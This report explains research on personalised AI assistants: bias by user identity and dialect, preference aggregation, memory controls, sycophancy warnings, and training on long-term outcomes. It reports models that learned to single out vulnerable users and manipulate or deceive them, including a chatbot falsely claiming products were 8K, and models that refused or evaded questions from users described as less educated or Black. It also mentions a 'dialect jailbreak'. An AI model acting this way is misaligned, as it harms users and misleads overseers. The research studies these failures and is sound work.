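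Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. In one refusal, it called the terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same question correctly for other users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented descriptions were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. But a stored profile can automatically add such a description to every question. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that preference training contributes to the gap, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

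Eloundou and colleagues used real requests, including 1.1 million from ChatGPT subscribers, and changed only the name the system had stored for the user. Because replies vary between runs, the researchers had a language model judge many pairs and then calculated

net rate of harmful stereotypes = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose users ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model suggests education projects half the time for both female and male names, a quarter of the response pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If it suggests them 60% of the time for female names and 40% for male names, 36% of the pairs fit the stereotype and 16% reverse it, so the net rate is 20%.

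In the study, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% across a random sample of English requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Accuracy and other measures of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. The results on race are less certain because the model's judgements of racial stereotypes matched human judgements less closely. Across four models and tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before, so training on feedback can reduce some kinds of unfairness.

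OpenAI still runs a version of this test. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it used more than 600 prompts on which an older model had often shown bias, but compared only male and female names.

Changing only the user's name can't reveal problems with dialect, because the writing stays the same. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reworded test questions in several varieties of English and found that models became less accurate on average. On questions they had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another when the wording was African American or Singaporean English. These drops probably overstate the effect of dialect, because a model that guessed correctly the first time may guess wrongly after any rewording.

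In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate dialect from stated identity. They prompted two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright, but its replies were often evasive, such as a request for a prompt it had already received.

| Wording of the request | Evasive replies from Gemma |
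|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 |
| Standard English, user says he is White or Singaporean | 848 across the two versions |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no stated identity | 16 |

After adjustment for the difficulty of each prompt, users who said they were Black received a refusal or evasion 7.5 percentage points more often than those who said they were White. Requests in dialect drew few evasions, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect slips past the model's safeguards. A simpler explanation for much of the effect may be that the dialect requests didn't describe the user, since the table shows few evasions for standard English without a description too. Describing the user at all seems to have caused most of the evasions, and describing the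 user as Black led to more.

Replies to dialect were also slightly more negative about their subjects, though this isn't always a disadvantage. When the subject was a politician with a criminal conviction, the replies to dialect stated the conviction plainly, while some of the others mentioned only "legal trouble".

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that models never refused to give career advice to users with any of eight stated identities, but their tone varied between identities. A user's language can matter more than any of these cues. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained mostly on English have higher error rates in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. A provider that tests only English names could find no gap even though users writing in Burmese get worse answers.

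### How shared training favours the majority

A model can be equally accurate for everyone and still suit some people much better than others. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyse what happens when developers pool ratings from groups that disagree. A single preference model learns a weighted average:

P(A preferred to B) = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …

Each w is a group's share of the ratings, and each P is the probability that its members prefer A. As Kirk and colleagues noted, a few paid workers may supply most of the ratings, so a group's share of the ratings may not match its share of users.

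Suppose 80% of ratings come from students who prefer a finished answer to a hint nine times out of ten, and 20% from students who prefer the hint just as strongly. The pooled probability of preferring the finished answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is 0.16 too low for the larger group and 0.64 too high for the smaller one.

Fine-tuning can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the best model under the usual training objective satisfies

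P(answer) / P(hint) = (0.74 / 0.26)^(1/β)

where β again controls how closely the model stays to the original. With β at 1, it gives finished answers 74% of the time. With β at 0.25, it gives them 98.5% of the time, and hints almost disappear although a fifth of the ratings came from students who wanted them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this concentration "preference collapse".

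Many people are in the minority on at least one preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one user can differ from the majority on formality, detail and style at once. If 20% of users are in the minority on each, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 0.8% are in the minority on all three, but 49% are in the minority on at least one.

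Pooling users' preferences preserves what they have in common. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), simulated users disagreed about how a virtual body should move, but all wanted it to stay within safe limits. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The pooled reward still favoured safe movement, but it overweighted the majority's preferred speed or direction. Pooled training is therefore easier to defend for safety than for preferences about teaching style.

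### Protecting smaller groups

Chakraborty and colleagues propose finding the groups from people's choices. Their method fits a preference model to each provisional group, reassigns people to the model that best predicts their choices, and repeats both steps. It then trains one language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. Other methods keep the groups separate and give each its own kind of reply.

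To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the larger group of students values a finished answer at 9 and a hint at 3, while the smaller group values the answer at 2 and the hint at 8.

| Method | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average with one model | 9 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's score with one model | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Give each group its own replies | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |

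To protect the worst-off group, the single model gives finished answers in five sessions out of twelve. The smaller group gains 3.5 points, but everyone in the larger group loses 3.5. That loss may be too large when the disagreement is about style, but it would be easier to justify if the smaller group couldn't otherwise use the product.

Separate replies look better for everyone, but the system must know which group a user belongs to. A student placed in the wrong group is back at 2 or 3. Each group also needs enough ratings, and the provider may have to maintain several models. Training a model for every individual is harder still, because most people give few ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the usual compromise of representing each person as a mixture of shared components, as the codes in PRISM-X did.

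Newer methods try to protect minorities within a single model. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each reply relative to the reward pattern of its own preference group, so that the majority's scores don't dominate. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses bias in the model that training starts from. That model may already favour the majority, and a penalty for moving away from it preserves the bias. The method therefore uses different starting models as references for majority and minority users.

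Early results are encouraging. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that learning rewards separately narrowed the gaps between groups. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), grouping similar users also served them better overall than pooling them. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

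### How averages hide harm

All these methods depend on the score measuring something worth having. Suppose 1,000 people rate an assistant out of 10, and 980 of them give it 8. The other 20 are vulnerable and give it 6, because it questions their harmful plans. After an update the assistant validates those plans, and the 20 give it 10. The average rises:

Before: (980 × 8 + 20 × 6) / 1,000 = 7.96

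After: (980 × 8 + 20 × 10) / 1,000 = 8.04

Breaking the ratings down by group would not expose the problem, because the vulnerable users would appear to have gained the most. The update would also pass a rule that protects the worst-off group, since the lowest rating has gone from 6 to 8. Spot checks could miss the problem too, because a reviewer who reads the conversations of 50 users chosen at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the 20.

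In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training can produce this pattern. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, some of whom approved of replies that were bad for them. In one experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from context and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It was not instructed to do this, but a model scores higher by giving each type of user the replies they approve of than by treating all users alike.

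The researchers tried two main remedies. In one, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. In the other, a second model removed harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In simulated travel bookings where the booking tool had failed, filtering stopped the model from claiming that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

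Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. The model's written reasoning was not much help either, because it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues did not study real users and ran their main experiments on a small model. Their results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in products. Sharma and colleagues found that severe risks were rare in real Claude conversations.

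Later work supports the general concern. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models to attract users' "Love" reactions, which messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often received. When training gave these reactions a large weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model's goodbyes became repetitive. With a moderate weight, the share rose to 2.0% without the repetition. Giving user feedback less weight can therefore limit this behaviour, but an overall percentage can't show whether some users receive much more of it than others.

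OpenAI now tests for harm to vulnerable users more directly, using simulated people who discuss mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance over long conversations. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. The score is still an average, the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy, so one dangerous reply among 50 messages would still give 98%.

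### Carrying out a fairness audit

An audit can start with groups where there is already reason to expect a gap. These include people who write in a dialect or a less common language, people whose profiles mention little education, people who state their ethnicity, and people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Vulnerable users need a separate comparison. The auditor can define this group by users' situations, for example that they describe a harmful plan or rely on the assistant for every decision, without asking for a diagnosis.

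| Outcome | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ask questions with known answers, changing only the name, dialect or profile | One version gets more wrong answers |
| Pushback | Present the same mistake or risky plan from users who seem dependent or independent | The assistant challenges dependent users less |
| Refusal | Count evasions and needless requests for information as well as outright refusals | One group has to ask again more often |
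| Later regret | Ask volunteers some weeks afterwards about advice they followed | One group regrets more, even if it gave high ratings at the time |

Regret won't reveal false beliefs that users still hold, so it can't replace the accuracy test. The pushback test should use conversations like those the model was trained on, and the provider should repeat it after each update. Williams and colleagues found that general-purpose tests can miss behaviour that appears only with particular users.

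As with the profile test, small samples can mislead. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly for one group and 75% for another, the gap could easily be chance with 200 separate questions per group, but probably not with 1,000. Comparing ten groups on four outcomes also involves 40 comparisons, and about two would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The auditor should retest any apparent gap with new questions.

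How large a gap between groups of users is acceptable depends on what the system is used for. A slightly cooler tone towards one group may not matter in a recipe, but leaving out a warning about a medicine does. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against fixed rules, such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's, because developers can't foresee every use of a general system. It recommends disclosing information about the system and testing it under different conditions.

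Most of these checks require no personal data. Invented names and profiles are enough for the accuracy, pushback and refusal tests, though people who speak a dialect should write or check the questions in that dialect. Haq and Saldías used reworded prompts checked against linguistic guidelines, and acknowledge that these may not match how people really write. When an audit needs real conversations, the provider can follow Eloundou and colleagues, who removed personal details, had a language model read the conversations and published only overall statistics.

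Measuring regret requires real people. The provider can ask volunteers to state only the characteristics being compared, store those answers apart from their chats, and delete them when the audit ends. It shouldn't guess users' ethnicity or mental health from their messages, because wrong guesses would corrupt the results, and even correct ones would create sensitive records that users never agreed to. It should also leave very small groups out of published results, since a figure based on three people could identify one of them.

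## Telling users what is adapted and giving them control

A fairness audit compares the answers that different users get, but each user sees only their own and can't tell how it would have read without the profile. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants which of the four first replies felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of trials participants picked the one they also liked best. They picked the model with a written description of them in its prompt least often, behind even the generic model. Participants in the Google DeepMind trial did notice personalisation, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned details about them. Users don't get that clue when a profile only makes an answer gentler or more agreeable.

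### What users need to know

Consent means little unless people know roughly what they are agreeing to. With a personalised assistant, they need at least five kinds of information to know this.

| What the user needs to know | What the chemistry student can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| What the system stores | Whether it still has the October request for hints |
| What it infers | Whether "easily discouraged" is a fair description |
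| How this changed the answer | Whether kind feedback means the work is good |
| What the system is optimised for | Whether a finished answer is good advice or just what users tend to like |
| Who gains | Whether a publisher paid for the assistant to recommend its revision guide |

Privacy settings mostly deal with stored data. But a student who lets an assistant store a note has not necessarily agreed to let the note affect how the assistant judges their work, or to let the provider make money from the note. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use people's conversations with its chatbot to help choose the adverts they see, and that the only way to avoid this was not to use Meta AI. The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune that the next worry was whether the chatbot would nudge people to disclose things that make them easier to target.

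Assistants need to disclose their inferences separately because users can't work them out from what they typed. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to know what an assistant had inferred about them and how confident it was, and they wanted to be able to delete the inference.

### Why agreeing once is not enough

Even well-informed consent can weaken over time. A student who switches memory on in October may be happy in December with an arrangement they would have refused at the start, because the assistant has changed what they want.

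The student's answer in December may reflect that influence too, but asking again still gives them a chance to leave. Asking works better with a record of what has changed. If the assistant reports that the student asked for finished answers in 17 of the last 20 sessions, up from 3 of the first 20, the student can check this against their original request instead of relying on how the arrangement feels. The provider can also tell users before they sign up what kind of influence to expect, for example that a tutor will try to make hard problems enjoyable.

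### Which methods people find acceptable

After the PRISM-X conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score six ways to personalise an assistant for usefulness, comfort and their sense of autonomy. The three scores were closely correlated, so the researchers combined them into one measure of acceptability.

Methods that ask users directly about their preferences averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer them. Participants were most comfortable with systems that learn from stated preferences and ratings of replies, and least comfortable with those that use physiological responses or psychological characteristics. Chat history, which commercial assistants rely on heavily, came in between. Participants found it useful but felt that it gave them less autonomy.

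These are attitudes, and people may behave differently when answering questions takes time. The participants had also given ratings in two studies, so they may have minded giving feedback less than most people. But the gap is large, and it suggests that builders could compromise by having the system infer a preference from chat history and ask the user to confirm it before storing it.

### What the main assistants offer

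The main assistants now have fairly detailed controls. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and help pages from Google and Meta. The dates show when each description applied.

| Assistant | What users can see | What they can turn off or delete | What the controls miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October 2026) | A memory summary, and "Sources" under some replies | All memory, the use of past chats, or personalisation in a temporary chat | The summary can omit details, and Sources may not show every influence |
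| Claude (August 2026) | A list of remembered topics, and links to past chats it has used | Memory, which users can pause or erase, and individual topics | Deleting a chat doesn't delete memories made from it |
| Gemini (March 2026) | Saved information and connected apps | Connected apps, or personalisation in one chat | A chat with personalisation off can still inform later chats |
| Meta AI (March 2026) | A "Memory updated" notice and a list of saved details | Individual details | It also uses age, gender and interests inferred from activity on Meta's products |

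An off switch for personalisation is simple, but it removes useful information as well as unwanted information. A student who wants to keep the October request and delete "easily discouraged" needs a profile they can edit. When the student wants a solution checked, turning personalisation off for one chat may be enough.

Memory is on by default for Claude's free and individual paid plans. Google also turned on personalisation from past Gemini chats by default when it introduced the feature. But Claude doesn't store information about subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and it then shows a notice each time it saves something about them.

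Deleting information can take several steps. To remove a saved memory fully from ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, then check files, connected apps and anywhere else the information appears. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, the user must delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app. Switching off memory in ChatGPT doesn't stop OpenAI from using some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

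These help pages mainly cover data and say little about what training rewards. OpenAI's Model Spec goes further by saying that replies should benefit the user and not serve revenue, but it doesn't tell users how much weight their thumbs-up clicks have in training.

### How much control users have in practice

ChatGPT has saved most of its memories about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that over 95% of memories were saved without a request, in data from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

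Both studies identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. They also covered ChatGPT's older list of saved notes, whereas it now maintains a broader summary. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so automatic saving didn't break its stated policy. But a user who thought ChatGPT saved only what they asked it to would have been badly wrong.

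The memories were often personal. Dash and colleagues classified 52% of them as psychological, including one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. They put 7% in the categories that EU law treats as especially sensitive, most often health, although OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. These figures are approximate, because a language model classified the memories and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes turned temporary symptoms into lasting descriptions of a person's health. For example, if a student mentions sleeping badly before an exam, ChatGPT could save a note about insomnia.

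Users may find it hard to see and delete such notes. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems of the kind developers add to AI agents. When users asked what a system remembered about a topic, the answers scored between 65.9% and 84.0% for completeness and accuracy. The best system carried out 47 of 100 requests to delete a fact, and three carried out none. No system made more than 3.7% of the corrections users asked for.

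The researchers did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and their setup may not have used every feature of the systems they did test. They also used language models as judges without checking the scores against human ones. Still, the results are a good reason to give users a list of saved notes with edit and delete buttons, so that they don't have to rely on chat requests. Users can check a deletion by starting a new conversation and asking something that the deleted note would have affected.

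Goel and colleagues also tried letting users say in advance what a system should not keep. Without a filter to enforce these rules, one system recalled up to 100% of the prohibited facts. With the filter, it recalled at most 15.6%, but lost about the same share of the facts it was allowed to keep. A student who banned notes about their mood might find that the assistant had also forgotten some of their coursework.

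### Do warnings protect people?

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether telling people about sycophancy helps them resist it. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label. Each of the other three saw a different banner, which stayed above the chat throughout:

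- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy label:** the chatbot is AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- **Impact label:** the same warning, plus a statement that this can harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows differences from the group without a label, as Cohen's d. Bold figures were statistically significant.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
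|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Less than 0.08 either way | **−0.18** | **−0.16** |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | **−0.11** | **−0.11** |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | **−0.15** | **−0.11** |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less. An effect of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen person who didn't see the label would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who did about 55% of the time. But none of the labels reliably changed what people thought about their own conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

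The warnings may still have had a small protective effect. For participants' belief that they were right, the margins of error for the two explicit warnings extend to about 0.2 in the protective direction, beyond the d = 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect they considered meaningful. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the chatbot's influence the labels removed.

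Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might distrust a chatbot and still follow it. The warnings didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may be what persuades them. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. A warning could even make people feel that they understand the system and can safely rely on it.

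A banner that stays on screen is also harder to miss than most notices. ChatGPT's Sources appear below a reply, where a student who already has the answer may never look. Users would probably learn to ignore a notice on every reply, so it may be better to show one only at important moments, such as when the profile changes a recommendation or the assistant stores a new inference.

### Explanations users can check

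A user's profile can influence an answer without being mentioned in it, so the reasons a system gives for the answer may not be the real ones. This also applies when a user asks why an answer was so encouraging, because the same model generates the explanation.

Gemini has a more useful control, "Try without personalization", which generates the reply again without the user's information. If Gemini rates the student's solution "excellent" with the profile and wrong without it, the student has good reason to distrust the praise. Replies also vary by chance, but the user can repeat the comparison, and it doesn't depend on trusting the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

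Anderson and colleagues want an assistant to give a short reason when it disagrees. Users should also be able to check that reason. If the assistant says "You asked for hints on 3 October", a student can look up the request and cancel it, whereas the student has no way to check "I think this is better for you".

Anderson and colleagues also want providers to publish what each mode is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They want providers to explain in plain language when a mode will challenge the user, and to report whether each new version agrees with users more or less often than the last on the same test cases. The test results matter more than the description, because any company can say that its coach mode supports learning. If the company also reports that the mode met 40% of requests for finished answers, up from 15% in the last version,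 schools can decide whether to keep using it.

### When informed users still prefer flattery

Some people may understand all this and still choose a flattering assistant. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of chatbots and friendships, just over half of participants chose one, though the options were not labelled. The warning-label experiment suggests that a label would deter some of them, but it had a small effect on people's willingness to return.

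Some evidence also suggests that users will not generally push providers towards more harmful flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic model improved people's accuracy on average where there was a right answer. It found little evidence that market forces or users' choices favour more distorting versions. The paper acknowledges that the result may not extend to subjects such as politics and conflicts between groups.

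A provider has little reason to refuse a well-informed adult who wants praise for a poem. When the user wants support in a quarrel, a label does little to help the other person, since the experiment gives little reason to think labels make users fairer. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that providers also need to improve the models, for example by having them ask questions or present more than one side before they validate the user.

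### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no single law in the EU or the United States covers all five kinds of information, but several laws cover parts of them.

| Law | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Providers must tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. | Whether gradual, unplanned flattery counts as manipulation |
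| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest platforms and search engines must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. | How far these rules reach private conversations with a chatbot |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People can get a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. | How stored data changed a particular reply |
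| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Known minors get a reminder at least every three hours. Operators need a protocol for suicidal users. | What the chatbot remembers or is optimised for |
| New York's AI companion law | Companions must say that they are not human at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators need a protocol for suicidal users. | Whether the reminders help |

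The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and its disclosure rule since August 2026. The ban covers techniques with a manipulative aim or effect, but it also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it is unclear how it applies to an unintended habit that emerged from training on thumbs-up clicks. The harm must also be significant, which would be hard to show for a student who gradually stops learning chemistry.

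The Digital Services Act comes closest to what Anderson and colleagues propose, since it combines an explanation of the criteria with an alternative that doesn't rely on profiling. But lawmakers wrote it mainly for services that distribute content to the public, such as social media. A chatbot that searches the web could come under the rule on profiling if the European Commission designates it as a very large search engine, but the rule much less clearly covers an ordinary conversation about homework.

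The GDPR gives individuals the most practical help. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memories because participants had used their right of access to get their own data. Where a company relies on consent, people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. But companies can often use another legal basis, such as needing the data to provide the service, so memory doesn't always require consent. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information, and usually require explicit consent.

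The state laws rely heavily on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable effect from such a label, but they tested it only on adults in a single conversation, and the laws are also meant to protect children and people in crisis. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper that argues frequent reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. The paper calls for companies to word and time reminders carefully rather than drop them. The California and New York requirements for handling suicidal users may do more good because they don't depend on anyone reading a label.

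A student in the EU could therefore get a copy of the note describing them as easily discouraged, ask the company to correct it, and complain to a regulator if it refused. But the student would have no clear right to find out whether the note had changed the AI's reply from "this is wrong" to "great start", or how much the company's training had rewarded the kinder answer.

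## Training and testing for long-term outcomes

Providers need something better to reward in training than kind answers, even if they disclose how much they reward them now. The obvious choice is users' later outcomes, such as whether a student passes an exam or regrets how they spent the term. Providers rarely measure these outcomes, and training a model on them is harder than training it on clicks.

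### Why late outcomes are hard to learn from

Suppose the student has 40 sessions with the assistant over a term and gets ten replies in each. The developer could get up to 400 pieces of feedback from clicks, each about one reply and available within seconds. The exam in January gives only one mark for all 400 replies.

The credit-assignment problem is the task of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. If 400 replies receive a single good mark, a simple training method makes all of them more likely, including the bad ones. Anderson and colleagues explain that training tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and available, in practice approval or engagement.

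Denton and colleagues point out that long-term outcomes are difficult to trace to a particular model behaviour because so much else in a person's life affects them. A student's exam mark, for example, also depends on the teacher, the student's sleep and how hard the exam was. Diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive too late to influence how a company trains the model.

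Random assignment balances out the other causes on average, but it takes a lot of people. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points and a better assistant would raise them by 2. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 2)² ≈ 880 students

A trial of this size could show which of two assistants is better, but not which replies made it better. The objection that long-term outcomes are too noisy to train on therefore has some merit. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up results only to evaluate models at first, and training on them once researchers have validated the measures.

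### How "long-term value" became retention

Recommender systems offer a warning for conversational AI. When platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly measured it by retention (whether people kept coming back), which is still a form of engagement. Platforms have a commercial reason to choose this measure. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes a Pinterest experiment with 24 million users, calls retention critical because sustained engagement typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions.

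Even a survey can end up measuring retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and judged the question by how well the answers predicted whether people came back the next day. The answers predicted this better than clicks, likes or responses to the question "Was this video worth your time?" In a 14-day test, a ranking system that used the new question increased retention, engagement and measured content quality.

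The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", but the paper predicts an outcome one day away. The question about returning performed better than the question about worthwhile time partly because the researchers judged both by whether people returned. People's average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

People may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes. A student who can no longer do homework alone would score highly on a measure of how often users return.

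Asking people what they value on reflection is a better starting point. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends explicit preferences, surveys and signals that take some deliberation or effort to give. It considers user-chosen settings the most robust evidence, but acknowledges that only a fraction of users ever change them. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) found that people who build recommender systems rely heavily on numerical metrics, and called for regular user studies to find problems those metrics miss. Surveys can work on a large scale, but the results depend on the questions asked. Someone can also sincerely rate a video as worthwhile but be no better off a month later.

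### Asking users again later

For a conversational assistant, the most direct method is to ask for a second rating once the user has acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this. It works in four steps:

1. When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini concerns one of nine subjects, such as homework, travel or shopping, the extension asks the user to rate it.
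2. It then watches the user's Gmail for a message on the same subject that shares enough words with the conversation. A booking confirmation might match a chat about a holiday, for example.
3. When it finds one, it shows the user the original exchange and asks for a new rating.
4. It also asks whether the user will share their browsing history from the time between the two ratings.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 of those 71 conversations and fell in 32. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed, a mistake that an immediate rating could not have reflected.

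Of the changes in the five qualities, only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five tests, one such result could easily be chance. The trigger is also limited, since an email about an exam result might share few words with a chat about balancing equations. Answering the questions may itself change people. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed them.

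Following people for weeks raises privacy concerns. BITE keeps browsing history on the user's own device and requests only the relevant part, one event at a time. Anderson and colleagues want any such measurement to be opt-in and minimal, and point out that companies already train on engagement data without auditing its long-term effects. A provider can also evaluate a model with a few thousand paid volunteers instead of tracking every user, though the volunteers may differ from other users.

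### Showing the consequences before asking

Some consequences take months to appear, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It addresses a weakness of ordinary preference training, in which a person rates advice immediately and has to guess how it will turn out. The guess depends on what the chatbot has said, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making the person too optimistic.

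In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers in a shop. It could see the price and features of three products, but the customer could not. Training went as follows:

1. The customer states a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questions the chatbot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a simulator reveals what happened, for example that the television isn't 8K.
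4. Only then does the simulated customer say which of two such interactions was better, and the chatbot trains on these choices.

The simulator does not use the chatbot's claims, so false claims cannot improve the simulated outcome. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. But consistent errors would still matter, because a simulator that underestimated how quickly students forget copied solutions would overrate the benefit of giving them solutions.

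Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 real people. In the table, "utility" is −1 if the person bought a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
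| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at first, so immediate ratings alone would have given a provider no reason to prefer the better one. In simulations, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while utility fell. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

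This is strong evidence that hindsight can improve training when a fact determines whether the advice was good. It is weaker evidence that hindsight would help with advice for a school term. The participants learned within minutes whether a product met a requirement the researchers had given them, whereas a simulator for the student would have to predict months of study. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage decisions.

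### Markers and predictions

Anderson and colleagues describe cheaper ways to give a model earlier feedback. One is to score each reply for markers that psychologists associate with well-being. These include helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's view, and giving emotional support without endorsing their account of events. For the chemistry student, a marker might be leaving them a step to work out.

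A grader can apply such markers immediately, but someone has to check whether they predict anything important. They are also easy to game. A model could give the full solution and then end every reply with "What do you think the next step is?"

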